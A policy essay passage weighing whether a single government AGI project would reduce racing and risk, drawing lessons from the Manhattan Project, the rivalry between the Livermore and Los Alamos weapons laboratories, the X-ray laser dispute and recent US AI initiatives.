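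Hadshar and Davidson discuss racing in the West by comparing a single project with several well-regulated ones, rather than with several unregulated ones. Regulators might slow all the companies down, and companies sometimes compete to look safer or to expose each other's faults, a benefit that a single project would lose. Their comparison depends on regulation that the United States does not have, as they partly concede when they list poor regulation among the ways they could be wrong.

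Pooling the West's computing power could give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to stop and test its models. But China might pool its own computers in response. A government that had founded the project to beat China would also find it hard to explain a pause to voters. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay, goes further and argues that his national-security account of AI is itself dangerous, partly because he is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

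The premise about power is the most convincing. If several companies can build advanced models, their experts may notice if a rival has secretly trained its model to obey one person. With a single project, few outsiders would have the skill or access to find out. A law could require the project to share its models and publish its risk assessments, but a later government could repeal it.

It is harder to judge whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more attractive target. If it grew very large, it might employ more people whom spies could try to recruit than the separate companies did. The government could also protect several companies without combining them into one project.

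The conclusion depends on how someone weighs these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent. A person who put it at 50 per cent might accept much more concentration of power in return for a better chance of a pause.

They mention rivalry between teams inside a single project in one line and give no evidence, but this rivalry could matter a lot. Suppose a project has only one computer cluster large enough to train its next model, and three teams want to use it. The director promises it to the team whose trial model scores highest after ten weeks. A team that spends three weeks looking for dangerous behaviour has only seven left to improve its score, so every team has a reason to skip the search, just as competing companies do.

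But the director can change the rules for every team, a power no company has over its competitors. He could make the three-week search compulsory, or combine the teams. The Manhattan Project paid for three methods of enriching uranium, each with its own supporters, but in 1945 its managers stopped treating the methods as alternatives and passed uranium through all three plants in turn. Centralisation gives one person the power to end a race, but he may prefer to let it continue if his own funding depends on fast results.

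### Why the bomb project went on

The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop such bombs in 1943. He had seen no intelligence on the German programme and assumed that its scientists knew as much as he did. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also supported his case for speeding up the American work.

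The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while Germany might have enough uranium. Allied fears lasted until the Alsos mission of 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The mission's scientists and intelligence officers followed the advancing armies and searched German laboratories. In November, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

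Groves had reason to be cautious, since failing to find a secret project does not prove that there isn't one. But he was judging the threat that justified his own programme, and Alsos worked for him. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes making people who have no part in building AGI responsible for intelligence about rivals, so that the builders cannot exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. She notes that several of the bomb's scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress.

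The project continued after November 1944 partly because of momentum. Its staff and monthly spending peaked around 1944, according to a chart in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. By the end of that year, the huge plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were largely complete, so even someone who regretted starting the project might sensibly have wanted to finish it, as in Kornai's account of soft budgets.

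Officials also worried about justifying what they had spent. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned President Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion with no guarantee of success. He predicted relentless investigation and criticism if the project failed. His warning is good evidence of pressure to produce a bomb before the war ended. But Byrnes recommended an impartial review by outside scientists, which an official who only wanted to protect the project would probably have avoided.

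The war with Japan explains more than either of these. Arjun Makhijani found that officials had discussed Germany as the first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943. They considered the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, instead, partly because the Germans would probably have learned more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The project's lawful superiors had therefore given it another purpose two months before Goudsmit reached his conclusion.

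Scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project for mixed reasons. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory in December 1944 because he had joined only to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the colleagues who shared his concerns most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. The laboratory forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example could not influence his colleagues.

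Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down about forty years later, but Groves gave similar testimony in 1954, saying under oath that he had considered Russia the enemy almost from the start. If so, Groves had a purpose for the bomb that would outlast the war, whatever his superiors had told him to do.

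We can explain why the Manhattan Project continued until August 1945 without appealing to institutional interest, although that interest may have made people less willing to reconsider. Staff and spending fell quickly after that autumn, and we would expect the opposite from an organisation that could protect its budget. The laboratories that remained provide better evidence of institutional interest.

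### A second laboratory and a test ban

In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb work, opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. Edward Teller, a physicist who had left Los Alamos, had complained that Los Alamos was too slow in developing the hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers opposed a second laboratory, but the commission gave way, partly because the Air Force was considering paying for one of its own. Two months after Livermore opened, Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device, which weakened Teller's case that it was too slow.

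Livermore's first test devices, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and one left much of its steel tower standing. But its designers later produced a warhead light enough for the Polaris submarine missile. Livermore and Los Alamos went on competing to design new warheads for decades, even though they worked for the same agency. This is the best historical evidence that a race can happen inside a government monopoly. Many officials wanted the race because they thought it produced better weapons.

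By the 1970s the two laboratories also had a common interest. President Carter wanted a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, which would have ended much of their work. In 1978 Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, told Carter they could not guarantee the reliability of ageing weapons without tests. Agnew later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind.

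Other experts disagreed with them. Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor, joined the physicists Richard Garwin and Carson Mark in telling Carter that inspecting old warheads and remaking their parts to the original design would be enough. All three knew the weapons well, but none was running a laboratory. Carter never completed the treaty. Agnew may have exaggerated his own influence, since the military's leaders also opposed a ban and relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse.

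The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and the laboratories continued to certify them for decades. This suggests that the laboratory directors had been too pessimistic in 1978, although they could not have relied then on the computers that later replaced many tests. In the 1990s their successors accepted a test ban on certain conditions, including a large and expensive programme of simulations and experiments, so the laboratories kept a mission and a budget. An organisation protecting itself would have accepted this, but so would honest engineers who now had another way to check the weapons.

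### The X-ray laser

A dispute at Livermore in the 1980s, described in William Broad's *Teller's War* (1992), is a clearer example because the person who objected stood to gain from staying quiet. The laboratory was working on a laser that would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into X-ray beams and destroy missiles in flight. In December 1983 Teller, who had retired but was still very influential there, told President Reagan's science adviser that the laser was entering its engineering phase.

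Roy Woodruff, who managed Livermore's weapons programme, thought this was badly misleading because the researchers were still trying to establish the basic physics. He drafted a correction, but Batzel would not let him send it. A year later Teller told senior officials that a single device the size of a desk might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff objected again, and in 1985 he resigned from his post.

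Meanwhile, physicists at Los Alamos had found that Livermore's instruments could make the laser look brighter than it was. The government eventually abandoned the project without producing a weapon. Los Alamos had an interest in embarrassing its rival, but it also had people who understood the secret measurements. This supports Hadshar and Davidson's point that a second developer can expose the first one's mistakes.

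Woodruff's programme would probably have received more money if officials had believed Teller, so his objection is unusually credible. It also shows that people inside an institution do not always follow its interests. But his superior, Batzel, could still stop his letters, and the White House had little other way of learning that he disagreed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting technical staff take a disagreement to a panel outside their own chain of command, with a representative to keep their names secret. This might have helped, but a panel inside the laboratory would have been of little use if Batzel could also have stopped its report.

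The laboratories had a serious defence of their conduct. On the laser, Batzel maintained that Teller had a right to his own opinion and did not speak for Livermore. This is a fair point, but it does not explain why Woodruff could not give his opinion to the same officials.

The directors' defence on testing is stronger. They had to vouch for the weapons, so it would have been wrong to hide their doubts from the president, who remained free to ignore those doubts. In 1987 Livermore told Congress that about a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems found after they entered service. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, examined these cases and argued that many of the problems came from too little testing beforehand. In his view, a well-tested stockpile could do without further tests.

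Congress could read both arguments, which is probably the best a government can hope for when nearly all the experts have worked for the same two employers. The situation could be worse in AI, because if one project hired most of the leading researchers, the government might have no equivalent of Bradbury or Garwin to consult.

### How far the analogy holds

There was no atomic bomb industry in 1942, so the government could create one without taking over existing businesses. AI companies already have advanced models, large data centres and millions of customers. A government project would have to buy, merge or command these companies, and it would probably inherit their rivalries.

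AI developers do not need the government's money as the nuclear physicists did. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, or about $100 billion in today's economy. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares this with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with several partners, which had commitments for roughly the same amount a year. The case for a government project therefore depends on security, safety and control rather than money.

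The Manhattan Project relied on companies, but they were in a different position from today's AI companies. DuPont, which had a large chemical business to return to, built the Hanford plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and handed the plant over to General Electric in 1946. AGI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have more reason than DuPont did to keep a government project going, or to resist one that stopped them from selling their own models.

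An AGI project would also have a less clear goal than the Manhattan Project had. The first test explosion, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, showed that the bomb worked, but people do not agree on what would count as AGI. The leaders of an AGI project could therefore claim for years that they needed one more model, and outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong. It would also be hard to tell whether the project had outlasted its goal.

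Secrecy may be the most worrying similarity. Bostrom points out that only a few congressional leaders knew about the bomb project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice president. Aschenbrenner agrees that this should not happen again and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Confirmation would let senators judge the people running the project, but not its results. In the X-ray laser dispute, officials needed a second interpretation of the data much more than another review of Teller's qualifications.

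The US nuclear weapons laboratories after 1945 are a better guide to an AGI project than the wartime Manhattan Project. Their results were secret, their work had no agreed end point, and their managers advised presidents on whether that work should continue. An AGI project would probably share all three features.

### What Washington has done so far

The US government has not started a project to build AGI, but it has moved some way towards owning more of the equipment and coordinating the work.

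The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, aims to use AI in science rather than to build AGI, though the order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Department is connecting its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train specialised models and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the government is relying on the companies that already lead in AI.

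Los Alamos and Livermore both belong to the Department of Energy, so the old weapons laboratories have gained another mission. They had good reasons to want it, because it could bring them computers, staff and standing. They are also a sensible choice, since they have decades of experience with supercomputers and hold data that no company has. A better test of their self-interest would be whether they give work to a university or company that can do it more cheaply.

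The administration has also requested $29.5 billion for government-owned AI computing. Even if the government spent all of this in one year, it would be less than a third of the annual commitment to Stargate that The New Atlantis describes. Officials could still use the computing to test models without depending on the companies that made them, and to run classified work on machines that no supplier could switch off.

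But owning computers also requires continued spending. If the whole sum went on chips that needed replacing after five years, the owner would need nearly $6 billion a year just to keep the same number running. It would also have to find enough work for them, as China's local governments found with their data centres. Congress could ask how much of the time the machines were in use and how much it would cost to rent the same capacity.

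Nothing made public so far suggests that the Super Intelligence Force will build models. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, according to Gizmodo. This makes some sense because the intelligence agencies know about foreign AI programmes and about spies in American companies. But if the force ever took charge of an AGI project, the director would be in much the same position as Groves was in 1944. He would be responsible for telling the president how fast China was moving, and he would also lead the programme that gained most from an alarming answer.
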